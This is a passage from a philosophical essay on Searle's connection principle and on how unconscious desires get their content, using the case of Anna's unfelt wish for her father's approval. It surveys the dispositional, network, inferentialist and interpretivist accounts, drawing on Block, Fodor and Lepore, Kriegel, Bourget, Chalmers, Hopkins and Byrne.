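Suppose the More Conscious People are conscious of using the rule, and that a certain brain state always accompanies its use. Suppose we have the same brain state when we say "singer". By Searle's reasoning, we too are using the rule, but a blockage keeps us from being aware of it. We can tell a similar story about the Ponzo inferences or the state that guides Anna's hand. So any argument that allows for the blocked desire for water also allows for the deep unconscious states that Searle wanted to eliminate.

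Searle could point out that the people who feel thirst are real and the More Conscious People are imaginary. But then whether a woman in the blocked group wants water would depend on whether there are other people who feel thirst. It would be very strange if her state lost its content when the last of them died.

A better reply is that being conscious of a rule is different from having a conscious state that applies it, just as a doctor can think about his own nerve cells without their becoming thoughts. Schröder, in *Token-identity, consciousness, and the connection principle*, attributes a similar distinction to Searle and argues that it doesn't work. Block can in any case stipulate that, in the More Conscious People, the state that applies the rule is itself conscious. Searle would have to say that this is impossible, but any reason he has given would apply equally to the blocked desire.

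### How anyone knows that the desire is unfelt

Block also asks what Searle means by "conscious". On one meaning, a state is conscious if the person can use it in reasoning and report. Two states could then be exactly alike in themselves and differ only in whether the person can use them in this way. It is hard to see why that difference should decide which of them has an aspectual shape. On this meaning, it seems apt to compare unconscious states to fish that keep their shape under water, a comparison Searle rejects.

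Searle told his commentators that by "consciousness" he means the subjective awareness or sentience that begins when we wake in the morning. Block had already asked how, if "unconscious" means that there is nothing it is like to be in a state, Searle knows that Freudian desires are unconscious. People discover these desires indirectly, because the processes that report on our mental lives have no direct information about them. For the same reason, we would not know about any feeling that came with them.

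A driver who reaches the office on "automatic pilot" remembers nothing of the journey, but there may have been something it was like to see a red light and decide to stop. In a 1973 experiment by Lackner and Garrett, people heard a different programme in each ear through headphones and attended to only one. They could report little about the other beyond whether the voice was a man's or a woman's, yet its content influenced how they understood ambiguous sentences in the programme they were following. Block asks whether Searle knows that there was nothing it was like for them to understand the programme they ignored.

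Anna looked for a wish for approval and found no pang. If Block is right, this shows only that her introspection did not detect one. He doesn't claim that such undetected feelings exist. He says that someone who wants to reform cognitive science because its states are unfelt must show that they are unfelt. That seems fair to Searle, who demanded the reform, but anyone who credits Anna with a feeling she can't find also needs some evidence for it. If she does have one, her desire is already conscious, and the connection principle is unnecessary in her case.

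### What "potentially conscious" could mean

Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?* (1994), ask what exactly the principle is, leaving aside whether it is true. Searle says that it conflicts with what cognitive scientists believe, so a satisfactory formulation has to do that and also be plausible. They argue that he hasn't produced one.

Cognitive scientists can accept the principle if it means only that we can conceive of any unconscious state's being conscious. They could probably also accept that the laws of nature allow it. Suppose a pill made people aware of the mental processes by which they learn and use a language. Any English speaker could then discover the rules of English by looking inward, but that wouldn't show that linguists' theories had been wrong. Cognitive scientists can also accept the principle if it requires only that some conscious state could have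 the same content as the unconscious one, since linguists often have conscious thoughts about grammatical rules.

Fodor and Lepore conclude that Searle must mean something stronger, that the same state that is now unconscious could have been conscious. They doubt this because whether a state is a belief, a desire or a doubt depends at least partly on what it tends to cause, and becoming conscious changes what a state tends to cause. The change might sometimes be so great that the conscious state would be a different one.

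One example is having a word on the tip of one's tongue. People in this state can't produce the word, but they guess its first letter and number of syllables much more often than chance. On a standard explanation, a representation of the word is active in them, but too weakly for them to be conscious of it, and its effects change radically once it crosses that threshold. Perhaps no event of having a word on the tip of the tongue could have been an event of remembering it, just as some whispers could not have been shouts. Fodor and Lepore don't insist on the example, but they say that Searle needs there to be no such cases and has given no reason to think there are none.

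The worry also applies to Anna. If she came to consciously want her father's approval, she might call him and ask for it, or she might feel foolish and stop posting the drawings. Her unconscious desire leads her to do neither. So it is unclear whether this conscious desire would be the old desire, now conscious, or a new one that the old desire had caused.

Kriegel avoids some of these difficulties by counting a state as potentially conscious if it could be conscious without any change in the laws of psychology. A looser standard would be useless, because even an amoeba could arguably be conscious in some very broad sense. His reading excludes the "singer" rule, provided that people can never become conscious of applying such rules under the laws of human psychology. But it seems to exclude the blocked desire for water as well, if the people who have it are built never to feel it. Whether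 Anna's desire has content would also depend on how repression works. Fodor and Lepore observe that, on Freudian theories, some states may have their effects only because they are unconscious. If Anna's desire were one of these, and a law of psychology kept it unconscious, Kriegel's reading would deny content to just the sort of desire that Searle wanted to keep.

Searle answered Fodor and Lepore the same year, in *The connection principle and the ontology of the unconscious* (Searle 1994). He argues that there is only the brain, which is sometimes conscious and sometimes not, and that we imagine two types of object because our grammar lets us speak of conscious and unconscious mental states. On his view, "talk of unconscious mental states is talk of the causal powers of the system" (quoted in González-Castán 1999, *The Connection Principle and the Classificatory Scheme of Reality*). If so,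 no single state has to be first unconscious and then conscious. Anna's brain only has to be able to produce the conscious wish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds both ideas in Searle's book. He sometimes writes as though unconscious states could themselves become conscious, but his argument supports only the claim about what they can cause.

González-Castán objects that if an unconscious desire is only a brain process that could cause a conscious one, we have no reason to call it mental. A seed can produce a tree, but that doesn't make it a kind of tree. On this account, an unconscious desire wouldn't be a kind of desire, just as fool's gold isn't a kind of gold.

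Searle can reply that "desire", like "poison" and unlike "tree", can refer to a capacity. We say that a woman has wanted a house for ten years although she has seldom felt the wish, so the word already covers more than the feeling. That defends his use of the word, but on his view, when Anna turns down a job, nothing in her is about her father's approval except in the sense that her brain could cause a wish for it. This raises the further problem of how such a desire could cause her refusal, which Prata (2022) presses in *A teoria disposicional de Searle e o problema da causação mental inconsciente*.

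### Whether an aspect needs consciousness

The argument may fail even before the question of what "potentially" means arises. Ludwig (1993), in *A Dilemma for Searle's Argument for the Connection Principle*, thinks the principle is true but that Searle has not established it. To get from step 4 to step 5, Searle has to claim that the brain processes of an unconscious person are not enough to give her states an aspectual shape, and Ludwig asks what "not enough" means.

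It might mean that no one could deduce the aspectual shape from a description of the neurons. That is plausible, but it is just as true of conscious thoughts, and Searle believes that the brain causes those, including their aspectual shape. An unconscious brain process might cause an aspectual shape in the same way, and then there would be no need to look for a link to consciousness.

Alternatively, it might mean that the processes do not cause any aspectual shape. If brain processes never do, then conscious thoughts have none either, which contradicts Searle's view that the facts about the brain always suffice to cause the mental facts. If they do so only when the person is conscious of the resulting state, Searle has assumed what he was trying to prove. Kurthen and Linke, in *The ontology of aspectual shape*, also find an ambiguity, saying that Searle uses "ontology" for whether a state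 exists, for what sets it apart from other states, and for its presence in experience.

Kriegel raises a similar dilemma by asking what gives a *conscious* thought about rabbits its aspectual shape. If it is some subtle natural relation between the thinker's brain and rabbits, an unconscious state might stand in that relation too. If it is something beyond the natural world, only people willing to believe in such things can accept Searle's conclusion. Searle's supporters could consistently say that it is a basic fact about the brain that only conscious processes have aspects, but they would not have given an argument for it.

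According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Van Gulick charges Searle with covertly building consciousness into the notion of aspectual shape. Searle's remark that the aspect must "matter to the agent" supports the charge. If this means that the aspect must affect how things seem to her, only conscious states could have an aspectual shape. If it means merely that a person can want to dine with Superman and not with Clark Kent, consciousness may not be necessary. Lois Lane might keep two separate stores of information about the same man, one that makes her light up and one that does not, with neither conscious at the time. Block expected most cognitive scientists to give this kind of answer, using a theory on which thoughts consist of symbols in an inner language.

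Searle would say that such symbols need a meaning of their own. He imagines a zombie programmed to look for water and to say that it wants water but no H₂O, and asks what makes its word "water" mean what ours does. He argues that another interpretation will always fit its words equally well, however much it says, so there is no fact about what it wants. This is the determinacy argument again, and as before, it is stronger for the finest distinctions than for the one between approval and reassurance. An opponent can therefore doubt that the zombie has any perfectly exact desires and still hold that Anna's unfelt state is directed at either approval or reassurance in particular.

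### Wanting something without being ready to feel it

Searle's account could be true even if his argument for it is bad, so we should also test it against cases. The best known is Peacocke's, which works like the earlier case of the person who sincerely denies being sexist. An employer judges, for excellent reasons, that undergraduate degrees from other countries are of the same standard as those from her own, but her hiring decisions make it clear that she doesn't really believe it. If she unconsciously believes that foreign degrees are worse, she has a belief that she isn't disposed to think consciously, and she is disposed to think the opposite. So believing something seems to be different from being disposed to think it consciously.

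Someone might insist that the employer believes what she says. In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne uses *intellectualism* for the view that speech and conscious judgement take priority when they conflict with behaviour. The view appeals to people who think that beliefs are intelligent states, and that only what is involved in language and conscious thinking is intelligent enough to qualify. But Searle cannot use this defence. It would make Anna's sister wrong simply because Anna disagrees with her, and he wanted to allow that people can be sincerely mistaken about their own desires.

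Henry Ian Schiller objects more generally that people can believe something without being disposed to judge it consciously at all. If he is right, the account fails even when no contrary judgement interferes.

Both objections have parallels for desire. Anna is like the employer, because she is disposed to think that she doesn't want her father's approval. In the converse case, whenever someone mentions music, a man feels that he would love to learn the piano. He owns a piano, his evenings are free, and his neighbour has offered him free lessons, but in twenty years he has never opened it. He is as disposed as anyone to have the conscious wish, yet it would be odd to say that he wants to learn as much as his feelings suggest.

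A parallel to Schiller's believer would be a divorced man who always takes the long way home, past his former wife's house, because he wants to see a light in her window. If he asked himself why he went that way, the question would end the desire before he felt it, and he would take the short way from then on. He wants to see the light, but the desire has no tendency to become conscious, because the circumstances in which it might do so would destroy it.

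Searle would reply that something interferes in all such cases. The employer's wish to think herself fair blocks the conscious belief, as pride may block Anna's conscious desire, and the divorced man's self-scrutiny destroys a desire that he could otherwise have felt. This is partly reasonable, since a poison is still a poison when an antidote stops it from working. But a chemist can say what a poison does when nothing interferes, whereas nobody has said what counts as interference with a desire. If Anna lost her pride, she might feel that she wanted her father's approval, but if she lost her doubts about her own work, she might never want it again, even unconsciously. We can say that the first change would reveal her desire and the second would remove it only if we already know what she wants. In that case, something other than the conscious desire has given her unconscious desire its content.

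The account still works for ordinary standing desires. Anna's desire to keep her flat produces the conscious wish to keep it as soon as someone asks, without therapy or the removal of obstacles. Plausibly, her desire is about the flat because it so readily produces that wish, and neither Peacocke nor Schiller gives much reason to doubt this.

Bourget makes a weaker claim about standing states than Searle does, since he requires only that their content be derived. Someone who accepts this can say that many standing states get their content from a readiness for conscious thoughts, without saying that believing or wanting something is the same as having that readiness. Peacocke's case is then no counterexample, because the employer's unconscious belief, if she has one, may get its content from conscious states in one of the other ways Bourget describes. Anna's desire might also get its content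 in one of these ways. Her relief when her father grunts his agreement and her disappointment when he changes the subject are already conscious, whereas the wish that Searle relies on may never become conscious.

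## Content from a state's links to conscious states

Anna's desire might instead be about her father's approval because it is connected with feelings and thoughts she already has, such as her relief and disappointment, whether or not she could ever feel the desire itself. Brian Loar held a view of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he believed that conscious thoughts have too little feel of their own to fix everything they are about, and that much of their content comes from "lateral connections" with other mental states. The network as a whole gets its content from experiences, mostly sensory ones. Horgan, Tienson and George Graham think that conscious thoughts have more content of their own. On their view, an unfelt state gets its content from its functional relations to conscious states, roughly what it causes in them and what they cause in it.

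In *Phenomenal Intentionality as the Basis of Mental Content*, Loar takes the psychological content of a thought to be how the thinker conceives things in having it. This is what we hope to grasp when we try to understand another person. Anna's sister tries to understand Anna by noticing what cheers her up and what spoils her week, rather than waiting for a single revealing thought.

Searle requires that Anna's brain be able to produce a conscious wish with the same aspectual shape as her unconscious desire. The network view does not require this, which helps it account for the divorced man, whose desire to see a light in his former wife's window would vanish if he asked himself about it. If he feels low all evening when the window is dark, and calmer when it is lit, a network theorist can appeal to those feelings to explain the content of his desire.

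Horgan and Tienson did not work this out in their 2002 paper. They say in a note that the right view is close to one of Laird Addis's, on which only conscious states are literally about anything, and a belief one isn't thinking of is mental because of its relation to conscious states. Taken strictly, that would make Anna's desire mental but not about her father. The Encyclopedia attributes to them the stronger view that such relations also give a state its content, and only this version helps Anna's sister.

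### Bourget's four mechanisms

Bourget is more explicit about how one state could get its content from others. He describes four ways a state could be derived, in the sense defined earlier, and allows that there may be more.

- *Deference.* The child who barely knows what a barrister is borrows the word's meaning from adults.
- *Composition.* The state of seeing red while believing that it is Tuesday has content because its two parts do.
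- *Dispositions.* A sleeper believes that monkeys like bananas at least partly because he would think so if something prompted him.
- *Matching.* Someone may think of water as the clear, drinkable liquid in lakes and taps. Since H₂O fits that description, her thought is also about H₂O.

Bourget also argues that a state can borrow its content from something other than a conscious state with the same content. In one example, Bob has been blind from birth. While he is in a long sleep, an accident swaps all the colours in the world, and everyone else agrees to swap the colour words too, so bananas are still called "yellow". Years later, Bob still hasn't heard about the change. He says some walls are "pink", and Alice, who can see and uses the words as everyone now does, says they are "pale green". Bob seems to be wrong. But if a sighted man had slept through the change and made the same remark,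 he and Alice would probably be thinking of the same colour and using different words for it. Bourget concludes that Bob's colour thoughts depend on other people's usage, or on descriptions such as "the colour of cucumbers". In the same way, Anna's desire could draw on her conscious thoughts about her father, her work and other people's good opinion, even if none of these is a wish for his approval.

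Bourget thinks that all unfelt desires are derived. A stick half under water looks bent, but someone who sees it needn't want it to be bent. He argues that dispositions to act in certain ways wouldn't be enough to make her want this, since the same behaviour always fits several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires. Other mental states, or dispositions to have them, are also needed. Even a felt urge is not enough. Bourget imagines feeling an urge to eat a slice of black forest cake while showing every sign of loathing it, and then being profoundly relieved when his neighbour takes it. He says he would have felt as if he wanted the cake without really wanting it. He adds that Freudian desires are even more closely tied to such dispositions than ordinary desires are, so they are derived too.

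This argument shows, at most, that a state needs relations to other states to be a desire, not that those relations determine what the desire is for. A slip of paper is a vote only because of the rules of an election, but the rules don't decide whose name is on it. Bourget also cites a more useful suggestion from Galen Strawson, that the notion of desire is linked primarily to being pleased if something comes about and only secondarily to action. If so, we can ask what would please Anna.

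### What would please Anna

Anna feels disappointed when her father doesn't return her call. She is pleased when he praises a design, and after a flat conversation she consciously plans to bid for a harder project. These feelings and plans, like her conduct, fit either desire, since by not calling back he withholds reassurance as well as approval, and her conscious plans are only about the next bridge.

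The feelings she *would* have are more informative. Suppose her father has a stroke, knows he can no longer follow a drawing, and tells her he is proud of her. Suppose also that the designer she respects more than her father calls her work excellent. If her father's words would delight her and the designer's would leave her unmoved, the links favour approval. If the reverse is true, they favour reassurance. Neither event has to happen for these links to exist, just as a glass can be fragile without ever being dropped. The links can therefore distinguish the two desires even though everything Anna has actually done fits both. They might also be mixed, in which case she may have both desires, or there may be no fact about which she has.

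The case is harder if the pattern of her feelings conflicts with what they seem to her to be about. Perhaps her father's words after the stroke would delight her, but the relief she feels now, when he grunts his agreement, seems to her to be about the design being sound. The network theorist has to decide which matters more, and the pattern seems the better choice, because someone who is wrong about what she wants may also be wrong about why she is relieved. But then her experiences contribute mainly the ideas of her father, approval and good work, while her dispositions determine which of these the desire is about.

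### Why a link should pass on content

Indigestion may regularly make Anna think about her job, but her indigestion isn't about her job. So a causal link to a conscious thought isn't enough to give a state content. This is especially awkward for defenders of phenomenal intentionality, because they raise the same objection to rival theories. They need to explain why a functional role gives a state content when some of the other states involved are conscious.

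David Chalmers gives the most developed answer in his 2021 lecture *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*. He defends a version of *inferentialism*, the view that a state's content depends on its role in inference. He uses "inference" broadly, to include moves from perception to belief and from belief and desire to intention. The simplest example is "and". Someone who accepts "A and B" infers A and infers B, and someone who accepts A and B separately infers "A and B". The meaning of "and" is whatever makes these inferences preserve truth.

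Inference alone doesn't settle what a person's thoughts are about, since one could reassign all their contents and keep every inference intact. Chalmers therefore proposes two tiers of concepts. Many of the basic concepts in the first tier get their content from *acquaintance*, a direct awareness of things like colours in experience. Other concepts get their content from their inferential links to these and to one another. He thinks that theories based on consciousness do well with perception but seem hopeless for concepts such as democracy, while inferential theories do well with such concepts but have trouble with perception.

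In a companion piece, *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, Chalmers shows how content could pass from an experience to a thought. A woman sees a wall as a particular shade of red and, taking her experience at face value, judges that the wall is that shade. The judgement inherits its content from the experience because the transition preserves content, and so can't lead from an accurate experience to a false judgement.

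Desires can't be true, but Chalmers suggests that a wider notion, "validity+", could cover reasoning about means and ends by considering whether desires are satisfied. He doesn't develop the notion, but it might apply to Anna. She refuses a job because she believes it would put what she wants out of reach, and her refusal makes sense whether she wants approval or reassurance. But someone who believes she has what she wants normally has no reason to keep seeking it. This is why Anna's anxiously continuing to post drawings after the designer's praise would support her sister's view.

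This also helps distinguish Anna's desire from her indigestion. We could invent a content for the indigestion that made sense of the one thought it causes, but her desire works together with many different beliefs. If she learned that her father admires timber bridges, she would start looking for timber projects, and if she learned that he despises them, she would stop. We don't expect the effects of indigestion to change with her beliefs in this way.

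So there is a principled way to say *which* content a role gives a state. It is less clear why the role should give the state any content at all, and Chalmers admits that this question remains. He remarks that explanations have to end somewhere, and that his account takes intentionality for granted in several places. A network theorist can say the same, but she should then be more forgiving of rival theories that also stop short of a full explanation.

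### Which links count

If all of a state's links to conscious states help fix its content, hardly any two people want the same thing. Anna and her sister may both want their father's approval, but their desires would differ in content because Anna associates him with drawing boards and her sister associates him with pipe smoke. Chalmers has the same problem with "bachelor". The inference from "bachelor" to "unmarried" should help fix the word's meaning, but the inference to "untidy" should not.

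His solution is to count only *a priori* inferences, roughly those that a person can justify without relying on experience of the world. But whether an inference is a priori seems to depend on what the thoughts in it mean, which is what the theory had to explain. So he looks for psychological signs of the right inferences. For example, a person may find an inference compelling without relying on any further premise, or may never be willing to give it up. He regards this problem as the most serious objection to his view, and says he is far from entirely confident that anyone can answer it.

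Strawson's connection between desire and pleasure is a starting point for the network theorist, but it isn't enough. An unexpected legacy can please a man who never wanted one, and a woman may feel nothing when she gets the promotion she has wanted for years. A better proposal links desire to both effort and feeling. Anna wants whatever her efforts would tend to bring about if her beliefs were true, provided she would also feel settled if she thought it had come about. This doesn't assume what she wants, and it excludes the legacy, because the man made no effort to get it. But it gives the wrong result for the promotion, so it can only be a rule with exceptions.

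### Where the borrowing stops

Anna's disappointment can help make her desire about her father only if the disappointment is itself about him. On Loar's view, much of the content of conscious thoughts also comes from the network, so the explanation may be circular, with each state depending on others for its content and none having content independently.

Bourget observes that if derived states don't eventually derive from underived ones, the chains of derivation must be infinite or circular. He thinks sensory experiences can end these chains, because each could exist alone. It seems possible for a being to exist for only a split second, experience the whiteness of a computer screen, and never have any other state that is about anything. Chalmers avoids circles by ranking concepts, so that each gets its content only from inferences involving concepts below it.

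The ranking gives Chalmers a new reply to the problem of plus and quus. Adding 57 to 68 is counting up 57 steps from 68. If the girl already has the concepts of a whole number and of the next whole number, and these apply without limit, then her finite habits of inference can determine that she means plus. But something must still give her the concept of the next number. Chalmers leaves open whether that source is a kind of intellectual acquaintance or another inferential role.

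Loar faces a different difficulty here from Horgan and Tienson. On both views, some states in the network already have content, and others get theirs through links to them. For Loar, nearly all of the content available at the start is sensory, so the ideas of a father and of approval must come from sights, sounds and feelings through a long series of links, any of which might leave the content unsettled. Horgan and Tienson start with more, since Anna's conscious thought that her father liked the piers is already about him and about his liking something. But they need the disputed claim that thinking has an experience of its own. They also say that how a conscious belief feels determines its content provided that the creature has "a sufficiently rich network" of other actual and possible states. If so, even some conscious beliefs depend on the network for their content.

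### Subpersonal states and the mouse's eyes

The state that guides Anna's hand to a cup also has links to consciousness. Her conscious wish for coffee triggers it, and it affects what she feels as she reaches. Early visual processing has even closer links, since it helps to produce everything she sees. If such links are enough for a state to have content, then many subpersonal states have content, and perhaps low blood sugar does too, because it makes her want to eat.

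According to the Encyclopedia, Horgan and Tienson accept part of this conclusion, that at least some unconscious subpersonal states have content. This is a problem only for someone who shares Searle's reasons for denying it, and most cognitive scientists would welcome it. But blood sugar should not count as having content, and the requirement that a state work together with many beliefs would exclude it. The same requirement would probably exclude much of early vision. In the Ponzo illusion, the upper line still looks longer to someone who has measured both lines and knows they are equal, so her belief does not affect the processing.

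Bourget first questions whether such states are mental at all, then argues that any content they have must be derived. He asks us to imagine removing a mouse's eyes and early visual system and keeping them working on their own. He thinks this isolated system would seem further from having intentional states than a digital camera does. If so, its states could have had content in the living mouse only through their relations to other intentional states.

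The example gives some support to the idea that content depends on the rest of the organism, but much less to the idea that it depends on consciousness. Removing the visual system cuts it off from the mouse's experiences, but also from the mouse's legs, memory and everything else that could use what the eyes detect. Someone who thinks that a state gets its content from its role in guiding an animal would expect the isolated system to lose its content too, even if the mouse had never been conscious.

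## Content assigned by an ideal interpreter

Anna's sister inferred that Anna wants their father's approval because this made the best sense of how Anna behaves. Uriah Kriegel thinks an idealised version of this procedure is what makes Anna's desire a desire for approval.

On Kriegel's view, *interpretivism*, an unconscious state has a content if and only if an ideal interpreter, under ideal conditions, is disposed to ascribe that content to it. Kriegel also means that the state has its content *because* the interpreter would ascribe it. This is a further claim, since two things can always match without one explaining the other. A perfect thermometer always matches the temperature of a bath, but its reading doesn't make the bath warm.

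The interpreter is an imagined being who reasons perfectly and knows all the facts except those about derived content. She knows how Anna moves, how her neurons fire, what she consciously thinks and feels, and what she would do and feel in situations that never arise. She starts with no knowledge of Anna's unconscious desires, because the interpreter's verdict is supposed to determine their content.

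The interpreter's verdict must also be a conscious thought. When she thinks that Anna wants her father's approval, what it is like to have that thought makes it about a father and his approval. The thought has original content, and Anna's desire derives its content from it. An unconscious verdict would need a further interpreter to give it content, and so on without end. Kriegel accepts that all unconscious content therefore depends on conscious thoughts of this kind, so anyone who doubts that thinking has its own distinctive experience should doubt his view too. Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, who inspired the view, also tie content to interpretation, but they don't require a conscious source.

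### Why Kriegel prefers an interpreter

In his 2011 book, Kriegel rejects three alternatives to interpretivism: Searle's dispositional account, the view that unconscious states get their content through inferential links to conscious ones, and *eliminativism*, the view that unconscious states have no content. In his later survey of the four views, interpretivism stands out because it explains the content of unconscious states and of things like words with one theory. Words, paintings and traffic signs can't become conscious, and they aren't connected by inference to anyone's thoughts in the way that beliefs are. Searle's account and the inferential view therefore each need a second theory for them, such as Paul Grice's, which traces the meaning of a word to the intentions of speakers. The interpreter can assign content to the word "milk" on Anna's shopping list in the same way as she does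 to Anna's desire.

Unity would be only a modest advantage even if the view had no other problems. People wrote and read the list and meant something by it, but nobody communicates by means of Anna's desire, so it would not be surprising if the two had their contents for different reasons.

Another advantage is that an ideal interpreter can assign content to subpersonal states. David Marr's theory of vision includes a "2.5D sketch", an intermediate stage at which the visual system represents the surfaces in view. Kriegel, following Martin Davies, notes that it is natural to say the sketch is about those surfaces, though it couldn't become conscious in any intuitive sense. Searle therefore has to deny that it has content. The interpreter can also give content to the divorced man's desire to see a light in his former wife's window, because she can work out what he wants without making him ask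 himself about it.

### What the interpreter would make of Anna

Kriegel's interpreter follows a principle of *charity*. She looks for beliefs and desires that make the person broadly sensible, so that most of his beliefs are true and most of his actions would help him get what he wants. Orlando (2012), in a review of Kriegel's *The Sources of Intentionality*, reports that Kriegel takes charity to mark a strong asymmetry between ascribing conscious states to oneself and all other ascriptions. Anna can know that she is relieved without using charity, but the interpreter needs it to get from Anna's relief to a desire that nobody feels.

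Charity first counts in favour of Anna's denial, since people are usually right about what they want. But the interpreter also knows that Anna looked for a pang, found none and concluded that there was no desire. Her conclusion was sensible but her test was poor, so the interpreter can think her reasonable and still think her mistaken. Believing the denial would also leave Anna with no good reason for the timing of her telephone calls.

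The interpreter then has to choose between approval and reassurance. Reassurance explains Anna's conduct only if she regards her father as a much better judge than her colleagues, which she does. Approval explains it whether or not she thinks he is a good judge. Since both fit her conduct, the interpreter considers what she would feel in other situations. Suppose her father became careless with age and warmly praised a design in which Anna had already found a serious mistake. If she would still have slept well that week, it is hard to maintain that she wanted reassurance that her work was good. If his praise would have done nothing for her, approval seems to be the wrong desire to assign.

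Suppose Anna would have slept well, and that other cases point the same way. The interpreter concludes that she wants her father's approval, and on Kriegel's view she wants it because the interpreter reaches this conclusion. The network theorist reaches the same conclusion from the same evidence, but thinks that Anna's feelings and dispositions give the desire its content without anyone having to interpret them.

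### How Freud assigned a wish

Psychoanalysts have assigned unconscious wishes for more than a century, so their practice gives some idea of what the interpreter's work would involve. Hopkins, in *Patterns of Interpretation*, argues that Freud extended a method we all use. When we watch a woman reach for a drink, we suppose that she wants one, and we expect her desire to cause her to get it. We also expect that she will notice she has it and that the desire will then stop operating, or in Hopkins's term be *pacified*.

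We check such guesses by comparing what people do with what they say. If someone's actions suggest that she wants a drink and she says she wants one, a single desire explains both. The more often this happens, the more confident we can be that we understand her words and her actions, and that she knows her own mind. Anna's case is difficult because what she says conflicts with what she does.

Hopkins thinks dreams can supply another check. After eating anchovies, Freud tended to dream that he was drinking cool water, and then woke up thirsty. The dream represents what Freud wants when he is thirsty, which is a good reason to think his thirst caused it. On Hopkins's account, the dream pacifies the desire for a while, even though Freud has not drunk anything.

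A more complicated case is Freud's dream about Irma, a patient and family friend. The day before, a colleague he calls Otto had told him that Irma was better but not yet well. Freud took this as a reproach, and that night he began writing up her case for a respected senior colleague, M. In the dream, Freud tells Irma that her pains are her own fault. She then turns out to have an infection, which would not be his responsibility because he treated only psychological complaints. M confirms the infection, and everyone knows that Otto caused it with a careless injection.

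Freud wrote down what came to mind about each part of the dream. Hopkins compares these associations with the dream and looks for a wish that would connect them. For example, Freud was annoyed with Otto for seeming to find fault with him, and in the dream Otto is at fault. A wish for Otto to be blamed would explain the match. Freud's desire to clear himself would explain both this part of the dream and why he spent the evening writing up the case.

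Freud's associations to the dream included a patient who had died from a drug he prescribed, and a friend who had hastened his own death by injecting cocaine, which Freud had advised him to take only by mouth. Hopkins suggests that the dream also expressed a wish to be free of guilt for these deaths.

The evidence is strongest for the anchovy dream, because Freud woke up thirsty and could confirm the wish directly. It is fairly good for the wish to be cleared over Irma, which fits what he had been doing a few hours earlier. It is weaker for the two deaths. Freud was the dreamer, the source of the associations and the interpreter, and someone with a long list of associations can probably find a wish to fit almost any dream. Hopkins answers that analysts can test each proposed wish against many other dreams and actions. He concedes that showing they have done so successfully would be very difficult,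 and he expects psychoanalytic claims to remain in dispute.

Suppose Anna has a similar dream, in which one of her bridges sags as the first cars cross it and her father stands at the far end, clapping. This would slightly support her sister's view, because the dream gives Anna his approval together with plain evidence of her incompetence. The dream would support that view much more strongly if Anna behaved in the same way when she was awake.

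Hopkins treats an unconscious wish as a hypothesis about what caused the dream, so an analyst can be right or wrong about something that was already there. Kriegel can accept this about human analysts, who are far from ideal interpreters. But the success of their method would show at most that unconscious wishes exist and that interpretation is a good way to discover them, not that interpretation gives them their content. A network theorist could welcome that success too.

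### When two interpretations tie

The interpreter might know everything about Anna and still find approval and reassurance equally good interpretations of her desire. For example, her father's praise for a faulty design might cheer her up for two days but not for a week. In that case, there may be no fact about which of the two she wants.

Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, considers a related puzzle about two people who are physically exactly alike and live in exactly similar surroundings. If the evidence leaves it open whether they have a certain belief, could an interpreter ascribe it to one and not the other? Byrne answers that the interpreter should treat both in the same way, as *indeterminately* having the belief. So if two interpretations of Anna are tied, the ideal interpreter should conclude that it is indeterminate whether Anna wants approval or reassurance, rather than choosing one arbitrarily.

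This is different from Anna's wanting both, which would leave her partly frustrated until she had both, and from her wanting one or the other and not minding which, as someone might want tea or coffee. In the case where her father praises her to an old friend and dies before she hears of it, it would be indeterminate whether Anna got what she wanted. But if he told her sincerely, and for good reasons, that her work was excellent, her desire would definitely be fulfilled, because that would satisfy it on both interpretations. A pay rise would definitely not fulfil it.

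That seems plausible for some people. It is awkward for Kriegel, though, because of the argument from content determinacy. In Brian Loar's version, as Kriegel presents it, content must always be determinate, and unconscious states can get determinate content only from conscious ones. If the interpreter sometimes leaves an unconscious desire indeterminate, content need not always be determinate, and this argument for deriving unconscious content from consciousness fails. Kriegel could reply that unconscious content must usually be determinate, or more determinate than physical facts alone could make it. He would then need to show that an interpreter can supply the determinacy that physical facts do not.

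An interpreter whose own thoughts are perfectly exact may still not know which content to ascribe to someone else. She can distinguish a thought about rabbits from a thought about rabbit parts without knowing which one another person has, just as a witness who saw one of two identical twins leave a house can think precisely about each twin without knowing which one she saw. The interpreter's best evidence is the person's own conscious thoughts. If Anna consciously thinks about her father as a person and not as a collection of father-parts, the interpreter has good reason to describe Anna's unconscious desire in the same terms. Anna's consciousness, not the interpreter's, then settles these very fine distinctions.

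Alternatively, we might stop expecting unconscious desires to have such exact contents. In *The Unity of Unconsciousness*, Crane disputes the common assumption that conscious and unconscious states have the same kind of content. If he is right, we may be wrong to judge the precision of a desire that has never been conscious by that of a conscious wish.

### Could the interpreter be wrong?

Byrne mainly discusses Dennett and Davidson, but he states a condition that applies to Kriegel too. We mustn't define the ideal interpreter as whoever ascribes the right contents. If we did, her verdicts would trivially match the facts, just as an ideal astronomer, defined as one who is never wrong about stars, would always be right about how many there are. So we have to say what the interpreter knows and how she reasons without assuming that she succeeds, and then it seems possible for her to fail.

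Byrne gives several examples in which interpretation fails. A man out walking glimpses a rabbit in long grass, thinks "a rabbit", shows no sign of having seen it and soon forgets it. He believed there was a rabbit ahead, since he would have said so to a hunter he met a moment later. But an observer who knows only what he actually did can't tell. Another man might give off rays that confuse anyone who tries to interpret him. A third might believe, correctly, that nobody is observing him, but change his mind as soon as someone started to.

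These cases are a bigger problem for an interpreter who has to watch people than for Kriegel's. His interpreter needn't be present, so she can't be confused by rays or disturb anyone's solitude. She knows that the walker consciously thought about a rabbit, and she knows what he would have told the hunter. Byrne objects to giving interpreters so much knowledge of what people would do, because nobody who interprets a friend or a foreign tribe knows nearly that much. The objection matters if the theory is supposed to describe ordinary interpretation, but Kriegel can reply that an ideal interpreter may know more than ordinary ones do. He only has to avoid giving her facts about what people *would* unconsciously believe and want, because that would assume what he is trying to explain.

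Byrne also argues that an interpreter has beliefs of her own, so a theory that appeals to her takes some facts about content for granted and can't be an account of what content consists in. Kriegel has an answer, because his interpreter's conscious thoughts get their content from what it is like to have them, and he uses her only to explain the content of other states.

The choice of principles is a more serious problem. Byrne mentions Simon Blackburn's distinction between interpreting people so that as many of their beliefs as possible are true and interpreting them so that they are as intelligible as possible. The two could give different results for Anna. An interpreter who cared most about truth might go to great lengths to avoid contradicting her denial, for example by supposing that she wants reassurance and knows that she does not want approval. An interpreter who cared most about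 intelligibility might find it quite understandable that a daughter wants her father's approval but cannot admit it.

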